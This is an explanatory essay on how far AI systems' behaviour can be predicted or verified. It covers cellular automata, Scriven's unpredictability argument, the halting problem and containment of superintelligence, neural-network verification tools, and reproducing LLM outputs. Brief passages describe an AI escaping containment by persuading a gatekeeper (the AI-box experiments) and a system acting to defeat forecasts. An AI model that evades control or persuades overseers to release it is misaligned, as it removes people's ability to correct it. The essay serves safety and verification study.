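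Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants under mirror reflection or swapping black and white. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) gives a much more efficient way to search for coarse descriptions that are themselves elementary rules. Song and Grochow used it to search all blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop, which would have taken about 10²⁷ years with the old method. They still found none for the same 16 rules, and whether those rules have any coarse description remains an open question.

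Fewer than 240 irreducible systems became predictable, because many of the 256 rules were easy to predict in the first place and a coarse description can be as complicated as the original. Some coarse descriptions also carry almost no information. Under rule 110, the block 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If one colours that block black and every other block of five white, the coarse picture turns white after one step and stays white. This is a correct prediction about a universal computer, but only about one pattern never coming back. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this example is trivial and that they had no proof that rule 146 was irreducible.

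They do have a less trivial, though artificial, example in which each cell holds both a letter, which changes according to rule 110, and a digit, which changes according to rule 128. Anyone who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits, however hard the letters are to predict. So an irreducible system can have features that are easy to predict and worth knowing.

Even rule 30 has some predictable features. Its first six rows contain 1, 3, 3, 6, 4 and 9 black cells, and according to MathWorld the number in row n stays very close to n. Row 1,000,000 should therefore have about a million black cells out of 2,000,001, but nobody knows a quick way to tell which cells are black. The pattern is also fairly orderly near its right-hand edge. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, reports computing the outermost 121 diagonals there down to row 2⁴⁰, about a trillion rows. Updating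 every cell down to that row would take about 10²⁴ operations.

*Prediction* (2010) notes that an office contains roughly 10²⁵ air molecules, and that the path of any one molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The air pressure in the room is still easy to predict.

The designers of an AI system can likewise forecast some things about its output much more easily than others. They may be confident that a language model will answer an English question in English but have no idea which words it will choose. The features they can predict may not be the ones they need to predict. For example, knowing that a model's replies are nearly always polite and grammatical does not help a designer forecast whether it will ever give out a stranger's home address.

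### Running a copy first

Designers who need an exact output can run a copy of the system before they let the original decide, and they do not have to understand the system to do so. Irreducibility limits how many steps a prediction can save, but a copy on a faster computer can still get through the same steps sooner.

Designers can predict a system's decision by running a copy of it, provided the copy has the same program and weights, receives the same input (including any random numbers), and finishes before the original's decision takes effect. A bank that collects loan applications during the day and sends out decisions the next morning can run the applications through a copy overnight. Its staff can then read the decisions before any customer does and stop the ones that look wrong. The copy's decisions will match the original's, except that small numerical differences between machines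 may change the result in a close case.

The copy is less useful when the designers do not have the future inputs, because it only shows what the system does with the inputs they try. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive about 10⁹⁴ different messages of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test. The designers have to assume that untested inputs will resemble the tested ones, but systems sometimes behave differently in use than they did in tests.

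Interaction makes prediction harder, because the system's outputs affect its later inputs. If a customer could plausibly respond in ten ways to each message from a sales program, there are 1,000 possible conversations after three exchanges and ten billion after ten. To know which one will occur, the designers would also need a copy of the customer. They can use another program to play the customer, but then they learn only how the system behaves with that program. The same difficulty arises when the system deals with other companies' software, because the designers usually don't have its code.

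A copy of the physical surroundings would have a further problem, because small errors grow in the natural world, as Turing noted. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula for how long a simulation of a chaotic system stays accurate:

T = (1/λ) log(δ/Cε)

Here ε is the error in the initial measurements, δ is the largest tolerable error, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. Suppose errors double every minute and the tolerable error is a million times the initial one. Leaving out the constant, the simulation is useful for about 20 minutes. Measurements a thousand times more precise would add only ten minutes. So even a perfect copy of a robot's software may soon fail to predict what the robot will do, because the copy no longer receives the same readings as the robot.

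Some decisions also have to be made immediately. An emergency braking system may have to respond within a tenth of a second of detecting an obstacle. A copy on the same hardware would finish no earlier than the original. A much faster copy might finish in a hundredth of a second, but no person could review the result in the time left. Designers can delay a decision until somebody has checked it, as the bank does, but only where waiting is safe. With emergency braking, they face Wiener's problem of finding out too late, even though they could compute every decision exactly.

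### An agent that works out the forecast

A forecast can affect the decision it predicts. Suppose a program reads a forecast of whether it will answer "yes" or "no" and then gives the other answer. No one can give this program a correct forecast, even by running a copy first, because the copy also needs a forecast as input and will contradict whichever one it gets. The obvious remedy is to keep the forecast secret from the program.

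The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that secrecy is not always enough. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) begins with forecasts that people can infer from what others do. When an insurer turns down a driver with a bad record, the driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident, and may avoid one by taking more care. Scriven then considers someone who infers a forecast from the information on which the predictor bases it. His argument assumes a rational person who must choose between two or more options and who meets two further conditions:

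- The person cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option to take.
- The person knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about the choice before having to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that a person will take a particular option. The person works this out and takes a different one, so the forecast is false. The information therefore implies either a false forecast or none. Scriven concluded that such choices are unpredictable in principle, even if something causes them and an observer can explain them afterwards. He compared the result to Gödel's theorem, because adding to the predictor's information makes new predictions possible but also creates new ones that must fail.

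Scriven anticipated the reply that one could predict that the person will do the opposite of the forecast. An onlooker might do that, but the person may want to defeat the onlooker too, and can defeat one fewer predictor than there are options. Scriven accepted that here too, a broad feature is easier to predict than the exact outcome. If there are 100 options, anyone can forecast with some confidence that the person will not choose the last one, but that rules out only one option.

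A year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson identified a hidden assumption in the argument. The predictor's failure matters only if the predictor had enough time and computing power to finish the forecast. The other person, whom they call the avoider, also needs enough to reproduce the predictor's calculation. Scriven assumes that both can finish, but the amount each needs depends on how much calculating the other does.

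Suppose the predictor can carry out 1,000 steps and the avoider only 100. The avoider starts to retrace the predictor's calculation but runs out of steps and has to choose without the forecast. The predictor can follow all 100 steps, including what the avoider does when it runs out, and so predicts the choice correctly. If the limits are reversed, the avoider can retrace all 100 of the predictor's steps and then choose something other than the forecast. The predictor runs out of steps before it can complete a sound forecast, so it can only guess.

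Lewis and Richardson trace the mistake to an ambiguity in saying that the predictor and the avoider both "can in principle do enough to finish". For any given avoider, there could be a predictor with enough calculating power to succeed, and for any given predictor, there could be an avoider with enough to escape. It does not follow that a predictor and an avoider could each do enough against the other. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept this stronger claim, and they thought the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion was a good reason to reject it.

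Scriven might reply that the avoider has no limit and can postpone the choice for as long as necessary. Lewis and Richardson agree that no predictor with a finite limit could predict such an avoider. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and then each waits for the other and neither finishes. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle. Scriven's own conditions also rule it out, since his avoider has to finish before the choice is due.

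Lewis and Richardson's objection seems to me to refute Scriven's claim about what is possible in principle. If an avoider stops calculating after finitely many steps, somebody who can take more steps could work out the avoider's choice. Scriven's argument then supports only a claim about computability in practice, that a particular predictor will fail against an avoider who has the same information and can calculate further before the deadline. The contrary program in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem works the same way. It defeats every program that must finish within a certain time limit because it has slightly more time, but anyone with enough time to run it can predict what it will do.

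An avoider can also escape prediction by choosing at random, which doesn't require it to do more calculation than the predictor. With n equally likely options, the predictor is right once in n tries on average. If the randomness comes from a program, the predictor can reproduce the choices by running a copy with the same starting number, but this doesn't work if the randomness comes from a quantum device. Lewis and Richardson set this method aside because it makes the avoider only as unpredictable as the device, which was not what Scriven wanted to prove.

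An AI system's designers face this contest only if the system meets Scriven's conditions for an avoider, which include a tendency to defeat forecasts and access to the predictor's information. Designers can also limit how long the system calculates and give their own copy more time. This takes little computing power for a program that decides in a second. But if a system works on a problem for weeks using most of a company's computers, its designers may lack the computing power to run a copy ahead of it.

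## Do the halting problem and Rice's theorem show that AI systems cannot be predicted?

Anyone with enough time can find out what a program does by following its steps, as long as the program stops. But people often want to know whether a program will *ever* do something, and then no amount of time is certain to be enough. Two theorems, Alan Turing's on the halting problem (1936) and Henry Gordon Rice's (1953), show that no single method answers such questions correctly for every program. The theorems do not support the conclusion, drawn by several authors, that nobody can establish whether an advanced AI system is safe, because designers need to check only the system they have built, and because real computers have finite memory. In practice, the obstacle is usually the amount of computation required, which can be enormous.

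### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and an input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run forever. Running the program answers the question if it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

Turing proved that no program solves this problem in every case. Suppose somebody had a program H that always finished and always gave the right answer. They could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input and works as follows:

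1. D uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
2. If H's answer is "it halts", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H's answer is "it runs forever", D stops.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H answers that it halts, and halts if H answers that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

D resembles the program that contradicts any forecast it reads, but hiding the forecast from D does not help, because D contains a copy of H and computes the forecast itself.

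### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to almost everything people might ask about a program's behaviour. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) state in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that any non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The theorem covers whether a program ever prints the letter X, but not whether its code is longer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

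An example from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows the idea of the proof. Take any computation T, and write a program that first runs T and then, if T halts, does something harmful. T harms nobody, because it only manipulates symbols inside the machine, so the program does harm if and only if T halts. Anyone with a method for recognising every harmful program could use it on this program to learn whether T halts. This would work for any T and would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

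The general proof replaces the harmful action with the property in question. We can assume that a program that never halts on any input lacks the property, because if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property. We then take some program G that has the property and write a new program that runs T first and then runs G on the input. If T halts, the new program gives the same outputs as G and so has the property, but if T runs forever, the new program never halts on any input and so lacks it. A method that could always detect the property would therefore again solve the halting problem.

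### The argument about superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that its program will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. The controller must determine whether a program R will do harm when given an input D that describes the state of the world. The example with T shows that no controller can do this for every R and D. To extend the result from programs in general to superintelligent machines, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

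Under their definition, a controller must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocks everything lets no harm through but makes the machine useless. A more practical controller would allow only the runs it can prove harmless. Neither counts as containment, because each blocks some harmless runs. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, there will be a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. The theorem does not imply that any of these errors are dangerous, since all of them could be false alarms.

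Researchers still make similar arguments. A 2026 paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claims to prove from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. Such arguments start from the fact that no method works for all programs and draw a conclusion about a particular program. Critics have mostly attacked this step.

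### Any program, or this program?

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers only have to predict the programs they are working on, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is quite predictable. The response draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

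A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable. A given program either halts on a given input or it doesn't, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, but it can be hard to know which. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, for example, nobody knew whether a program searching for a counterexample would halt.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver to illustrate how hard particular programs can be to analyze. Among Turing machines with a given number of states, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. At the time, nobody had identified the busy beaver with five states. The best candidate halted after 47,176,870 steps, and researchers believed that about 40 other machines would never halt but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed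 the proofs and confirmed the candidate. With six states, at least one machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine, with vastly more states, would be even harder to judge. I don't think size alone determines how hard a machine is to judge. Busy beavers are the most extreme machines of their size, but a long program may consist of simple parts that people can check one at a time.

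CSER's objection needs a qualification, because even for a single program there may be no proof to find. For any fixed set of sound mathematical axioms, some programs run forever but cannot be proved to do so from those axioms. Otherwise one could solve the halting problem by searching through all possible proofs until one settled the case. Designers can avoid this problem by using only programs they have proved safe. They will reject some safe programs, but they don't need a method that works for every program, because they can choose which ones to build.

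People who verify ordinary software already work on particular programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth Competition on Software Verification, in which automatic tools try to determine whether given programs have given properties. Many of these programs are in C or Java, which can express any computation, so no tool could succeed on every program written in them. A tool can still give correct answers about the programs in the competition.

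Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such methods would not work for a superintelligent machine, partly because its programming language could express any computation. The competition shows that this alone isn't an obstacle. Their other, better reason is that the machine would take the state of the world as its input, and nobody has a complete description of the world to use in a proof.

CSER also questioned the assumption that a superintelligent machine must run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for the ones they choose, and designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. That restriction would make many AI agents less useful, because their usefulness comes from writing and running their own code. CSER did not claim that AI systems will be easy to predict, and it accepted that complex programs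 can have unintended consequences, which it called a great potential source of risk.

### Does Rice's theorem apply to intelligence?

Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem may not cover the properties that matter for AI safety. The theorem covers semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes, but people also care about how the program computes it. Fox thinks people would be less inclined to call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each question, even if its answers were just as good. Similarly, a program might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give the same harmless output as a program that never handled the secret. Anyone watching its memory could still have read the secret. Fox therefore suspects that intelligence and containment are not purely semantic, in which case Rice's theorem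 does not show that they are undecidable.

Fox considers it an open question whether these properties are decidable, and sees some reasons to expect that containment is not. One is a series of five experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper over chat to release him. He succeeded three times. These experiments are evidence that people can be persuaded, but they have little bearing on whether a mathematical property is decidable.

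A better reason for doubt comes from changing the example with T so that the program takes an input of n symbols and runs T for only n steps. If T has ended by then, the program does harm. Otherwise it stops, so it is quick on every input. If T halts after a million steps, every input of a million symbols or more leads to harm, and if T never halts, no input does. So even for programs that are always quick, no general method can tell whether some input will make them do harm. The argument can be adapted to intelligence by making a quick, intelligent program output nonsense once T has ended. Requiring a program to be fast therefore takes it outside Rice's theorem as Fox states it, but does not by itself make its behaviour decidable.

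### Building only systems that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems, and propose that designers build only systems that are certain to halt. Many neural networks already are, because they have a fixed number of layers and each layer performs a fixed number of operations. If such a network's input has a fixed length of L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. Given a rule for which outputs are acceptable, designers could in principle run the network on every input to find out whether it ever breaks the rule. The question is therefore decidable, though Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it is intractable.

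The limit on input length is as important as halting. The program that runs T for n steps halts on every input, but there are infinitely many inputs, and no general method can determine whether any of them leads to harm. Melo and colleagues write that making halting decidable also makes other properties decidable, including whether the system does what its designers want, but this is true only if the inputs are limited too.

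Halting is also harder to guarantee once a system contains loops. A language model stops when it produces an end token, which might never happen, so developers stop it after a fixed number of tokens. An agent may call the model repeatedly, in an outer loop that need not have a limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any reward the system could earn by continuing. The counter is the better safeguard because, unlike the penalty, it doesn't depend on the system pursuing the reward its designers specified, which is one of the things they would want to verify.

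Melo and colleagues propose a filter that tests each output as the network produces it, so designers do not have to check every possible output in advance. The filter replaces any output that breaks a set rule with a harmless default. The filtered system can never break the rule, however complicated the network is, and each decision requires only one extra check. Writing the rule is the hard part. A program can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but nobody has written one that recognises every piece of harmful advice. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that a system that halts may still do the wrong thing.

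### From undecidable to intractable

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable depends on the Turing machine's unlimited tape. Real computers have a fixed amount of memory. A machine with M bits of memory, counting everything it stores, can be in at most 2ᴹ states. If it receives no new input and uses no randomness, each state determines the next one. Once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same sequence forever.

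A machine with 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 characters of ordinary text, must therefore halt or start to repeat itself within 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Running it for that many steps would show whether it halts, so halting is decidable for a computer with fixed memory. This is no help in practice, because at 10¹⁸ steps a second, 2³⁰⁰ steps would take about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years.

Melo and colleagues write that checking a finite computer in this way takes a much larger computer. This overstates the memory required. The checking machine must hold a copy of the first machine's state and a step counter of about the same size, so it needs little more than twice the memory. The real problem is time. Melo and colleagues recommend keeping the number of possibilities to about 2⁸⁰, which a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second could go through in two weeks. However, even 2³⁰⁰ is only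 an upper limit. Many programs halt long before they reach it, and people can often prove that a program will loop forever without running it.

Gumbau Mezquita replies directly to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He grants that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that the search would require an impractical amount of computation. He says the task is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. He compares the task to playing chess perfectly.

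His complexity result shows less than he claims. He assumes that some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time solution, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved, and concludes that some safety checks must take exponential time. But the assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. The result also covers only the worst case, so it does not show that any particular system takes a long time to check.

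Gumbau Mezquita also points out that no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds across all finite hardware configurations. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But designers who know how much memory their system has do not need a guarantee that covers computers of every size.

His most interesting argument is about systems that modify themselves. He describes self-modification as a rule that takes the code of one version and produces the code of the next. For certain rules, he shows that no algorithm can tell, for every starting program, whether the next version will have the same status, safe or unsafe, as the present one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

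This is again a theorem about arbitrary programs. Designers could allow a system to modify itself only when there is a proof that the new version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrificing generality, and he has a point, since the system would have to give up any improvement that nobody could prove safe. But a system restricted in this way can still modify itself and have lasting guarantees. On a computer with fixed memory, the program's code is also part of the machine's state, so rewriting the code is a step from one state to the next, and the limit of 2ᴹ steps still applies.

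Self-modification does create a practical problem, because a proof about one version of a system may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita notes that if the new version starts work before anyone has finished checking it, it acts without a valid certificate in the meantime. The system could wait for the check instead, but the delay might be long.

### Proofs about trained networks

Designers of neural networks are likely to ask whether any input within a certain range leads to an unacceptable output, but they seldom need to ask whether the network will halt. In networks that replace negative sums with zero, each unit (the part that computes one sum) is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed combination of on and off units, each output of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Linear programming can then quickly establish whether any input in the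 range that produces this combination leads to an unacceptable output. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check.

Guy Katz and colleagues' 2017 paper on the verification tool Reluplex argued that this problem is NP-complete. This means that its solutions are quick to check, and that a polynomial-time method for finding them would give one for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Here a solution is an input that breaks the rule, which anyone can check by running the network. A proof that no such input exists may be much longer. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer of units.

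A network that represents a logical formula illustrates why. Its inputs a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or B or not C", the sum a + b + (1 − c) is at least 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A unit that receives 1 minus this sum outputs 0 for a true clause and 1 for a false one, so a network with one such unit per clause can count the false clauses. Two more units per input are enough to detect values between 0 and 1. The count can reach zero exactly when the formula can be true, and every known method for deciding whether a formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case.

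Networks trained for practical use need not resemble this worst case. Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 on-off units, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Reluplex still proved many of the properties they tested. For example, it proved that, in a specified range of situations, a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. It also found inputs that violated some properties, and it ran out of time on others.

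Verification tools can avoid checking most of the combinations by finding units that cannot switch. Suppose the inputs x and y both lie between 0 and 1. A unit that receives x + y + 1 is always on, because the sum is never less than 1. A unit that receives x − y could be on or off. The tool can examine both cases separately, or it can calculate rough limits on the unit's output that cover both. If the rough limits are enough to prove the property, the tool does not have to examine the cases separately. Otherwise, if 280 of the 300 units cannot switch, at most 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, remain to be checked.

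The difficulty therefore depends on the property as well as on the size of the network. A narrow range of inputs usually leaves fewer units undecided. For an image classifier, researchers typically try to prove that tiny changes to one picture will not change its label, and tools can do this for some networks with millions of weights. A property that covers all pictures of cats would be much harder to prove. It would also be hard to state, because nobody has a formula that picks out those pictures.

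Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of test problems. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final tests, which makes it harder to tune a tool to the exact problems. The next year's competition was meant to compare how fast the tools are and how well they handle larger problems, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

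No tool is best at everything. In the 2022 competition, some tools with similar overall results each solved many problems that the others could not. This is further evidence that the number of units is a poor guide to how hard a case will be. Networks that control a physical system are harder to verify for another reason. Each output affects the next input, so a tool has to follow the possible consequences over time. In a separate 2026 competition for such systems, researchers applied four tools to 12 problems.

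A large language model is a much harder case. One with 10¹¹ weights is thousands of times larger than a network with a few million, and its designers want assurances about an enormous range of possible messages. The competition's tools also need the property stated as a precise condition on numbers, which is much harder to do for "the reply contains a stranger's home address" than for "the aircraft is within 500 metres".

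### Software written to be proved correct

Programmers who write software by hand can make it much easier to verify. For example, suppose a loop starts with a counter at 1,000, subtracts one on each pass and stops at zero. If every pass finishes and nothing else changes the counter, the loop must stop after 1,000 passes. This proof is short even if the program has more possible states than anyone could list. CSER's researchers point out that engineers have used formal methods to guarantee that an operating system is correctly implemented, and that programmers can deliberately write code to make such proofs easier.

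Melo and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI by starting with a small set of components that provably have some desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. Designers could then build infinitely many different systems and know that all of them have the property, without searching through their states. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the method does not cover systems built in other ways. However, it works only for properties that designers can define precisely and preserve at every step.

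Training makes this harder, because designers do not choose a network's weights individually and so cannot choose them to suit a proof. But they can write the surrounding code with a proof in mind. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that reports how confident it is that a picture shows a cat. The network might produce any number, but one more line of code can replace numbers below 0 with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. This guarantees a result between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are, though a picture that scores 0.9 may still be unlikely to show a cat.

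## Can designers reproduce a decision their system has made?

Designers can usually reproduce a decision exactly if they have kept the weights, the complete input and a record of the conditions under which the system ran. Without that record, the same model may produce a different output from the same input, even with all deliberate randomness switched off. Retraining the system from the same data is less reliable because it tends to produce slightly different weights, which may change some decisions. Outsiders without access to the weights cannot rerun the system, but the operator can give them a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output. By 2026 such proofs had become practical for some large models, though generating one still took far more computation than producing the output.

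### Random choices

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program that runs it then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in contention, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 0.5. At temperature 0 the program skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score.

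A second run is very unlikely to repeat a long sampled reply by chance. If every token in a 500-token reply had a 90 per cent probability, about one run in 10²³ would reproduce it.

Designers can still make sampling repeatable. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law-review article by computer scientists and lawyers, recommended that software compute all its random choices from one small recorded number, called a seed. In the example above, the program might compute a number between 0 and 1 from the seed and take the first token if the number is below 0.73. Anyone with the seed can compute the same number and make the same choice.

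### Why the same input can give different outputs

People who send the same question to a hosted model at temperature 0 still get different answers, even though temperature 0 should make a seed unnecessary. Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers usually round the numbers in a neural network to a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The lab's engineers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. The correct total was zero, and all the errors were smaller than 10⁻¹⁶.

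Rounding alone does not explain why the order of the additions would change from one run to the next. Some programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU) use an operation called an atomic add, which adds the results from the GPU's many cores as they arrive, in an unpredictable order. The calculation that produces a language model's output typically contains no atomic adds, so the popular theory that they cause the variation is usually wrong. When the engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got an identical result every time.

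They found that the main cause was the number of other requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, the program can give each long sum to a single core, which adds the terms in order. If the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and then add the partial results. Splitting the sum changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

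The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But each user's output depends on how busy the server was, which the user cannot see or control.

A difference in the last digit of a score matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. It can then change which one ranks first, and because each new token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the output may change too.

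The lab tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with replies of 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

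This result comes from one prompt and one model, and shorter replies would have differed less. A system that answers only "approve" or "refuse" will probably repeat its decision unless the two answers have almost equal scores. Different wording also doesn't have to mean a different decision, since both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. But a system that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it decides has many more chances to diverge.

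### Fixing the order or recording it

The lab rewrote the programs that perform the sums so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" programs, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new programs were slower, though the engineers had not put much effort into making them fast. In a separate test with a smaller model, the server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with its normal programs, 55 seconds with a first version of the new ones and 42 seconds with an improved version.

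Less than two weeks later, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, announced their version of the remedy in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a repeatable answer forced the whole batch to use the slower programs, which cut the server's output by 56 per cent. It suggests that this slowdown may be why people mostly use repeatable inference for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) found that one matrix multiplication took up to 36.2 times as long. *EigenAI* (2026) claims that its system adds only about 1.8 per cent to the time for a complete reply.

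These figures measure different things. The factor of 36.2 is the worst result for one operation, and a complete reply involves many others. EigenAI's figure is for programs written for one family of GPUs, and it comes from the system's own builders. Repeatability seems to add little overhead when an operator can tune the software to fixed hardware, but much more when the operator switches it on in a general-purpose server.

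*CoRun* proposes a remedy with less overhead. Most standard programs give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch's shape stays the same. The server can therefore pad small batches to a fixed shape and keep using the fast programs.

Fixing the arithmetic does not make a decision reproducible if the rest of the server behaves differently from run to run. *Vosti* (2026) points out that a server may process a long prompt in pieces, reuse stored results from an earlier request, or check several possible next tokens at once. These choices can change the numbers that go into the arithmetic, even though they are supposed to affect only speed.

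Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, takes the opposite approach of leaving the fast programs alone and recording the conditions. Cankaya ran several families of models on rented GPUs with unmodified software. Repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as four things stayed the same besides the batch size:

- the model of GPU
- the versions of the software
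- the number format of the weights and the program that handles it
- the number of GPUs sharing each layer's calculations

Two GPUs of the same model gave identical results. The only real randomness came from one program that used atomic adds to unpack compressed weights. When another program did the unpacking, the outputs repeated exactly.

Most of these conditions stay fixed while a server is running, so the operator has to record them only once. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number per step, or about 500 for a 500-token reply.

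The person repeating the calculation does not need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs, using among other things a four-gigabyte table of one GPU instruction's results for every possible input. In tests, it reproduced the GPU's numbers exactly. Most tests covered separate parts of a model with four billion weights, and one covered a complete pass through it. This is close to the pencil-and-paper calculation that makes every decision computable in principle, except that the person must also copy the machine's rounding errors.

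Knowing the batch size may not be enough to reproduce every model's decisions. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks (experts). *DiFR* (2025) explains that if each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens, the choice of expert for one user's token can depend on what other users have sent. To replay such a decision, the operator would have to keep the other users' requests as well. Cankaya never saw the content of neighbouring requests affect a result, so the problem may occur only in systems with such limits.

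### Replaying an agent

An agent is harder to replay because much of its input comes from outside the system. Suppose somebody asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and a week later asks why it chose a particular airline. If the designers simply run the agent again, it will find different prices. The airline's website may have a new layout, and the company that supplies the language model may have replaced it with a newer version under the same name.

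To replay the agent, the designers must give it the responses it received the first time. This also stops it from buying a second ticket. The log therefore needs more than the final decision and the user's request:

| What the log must hold | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact weights, in the number format the system used | A compressed copy of the model gives slightly different scores |
| The full input, including hidden instructions and earlier messages | The model reads all of it before choosing a token |
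| The temperature, other sampling settings and the seed | Together they determine the random choices |
| The GPU model, the software versions and the number of GPUs sharing each layer | They affect how the system adds and rounds |
| The batch size at every step | It can change the order of the additions |
| Every web page and tool response the agent received, in order | The originals may have changed or disappeared |

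The weights take up the most space. A model with 10¹¹ weights at two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes, but the designers need only one copy of each version. Kroll and colleagues note, however, that some systems update themselves after every decision, so the rule that decided a case may already be out of date when somebody asks to see it. Their designers would have to save the weights very often, or record every update so that they could replay the updates in order.

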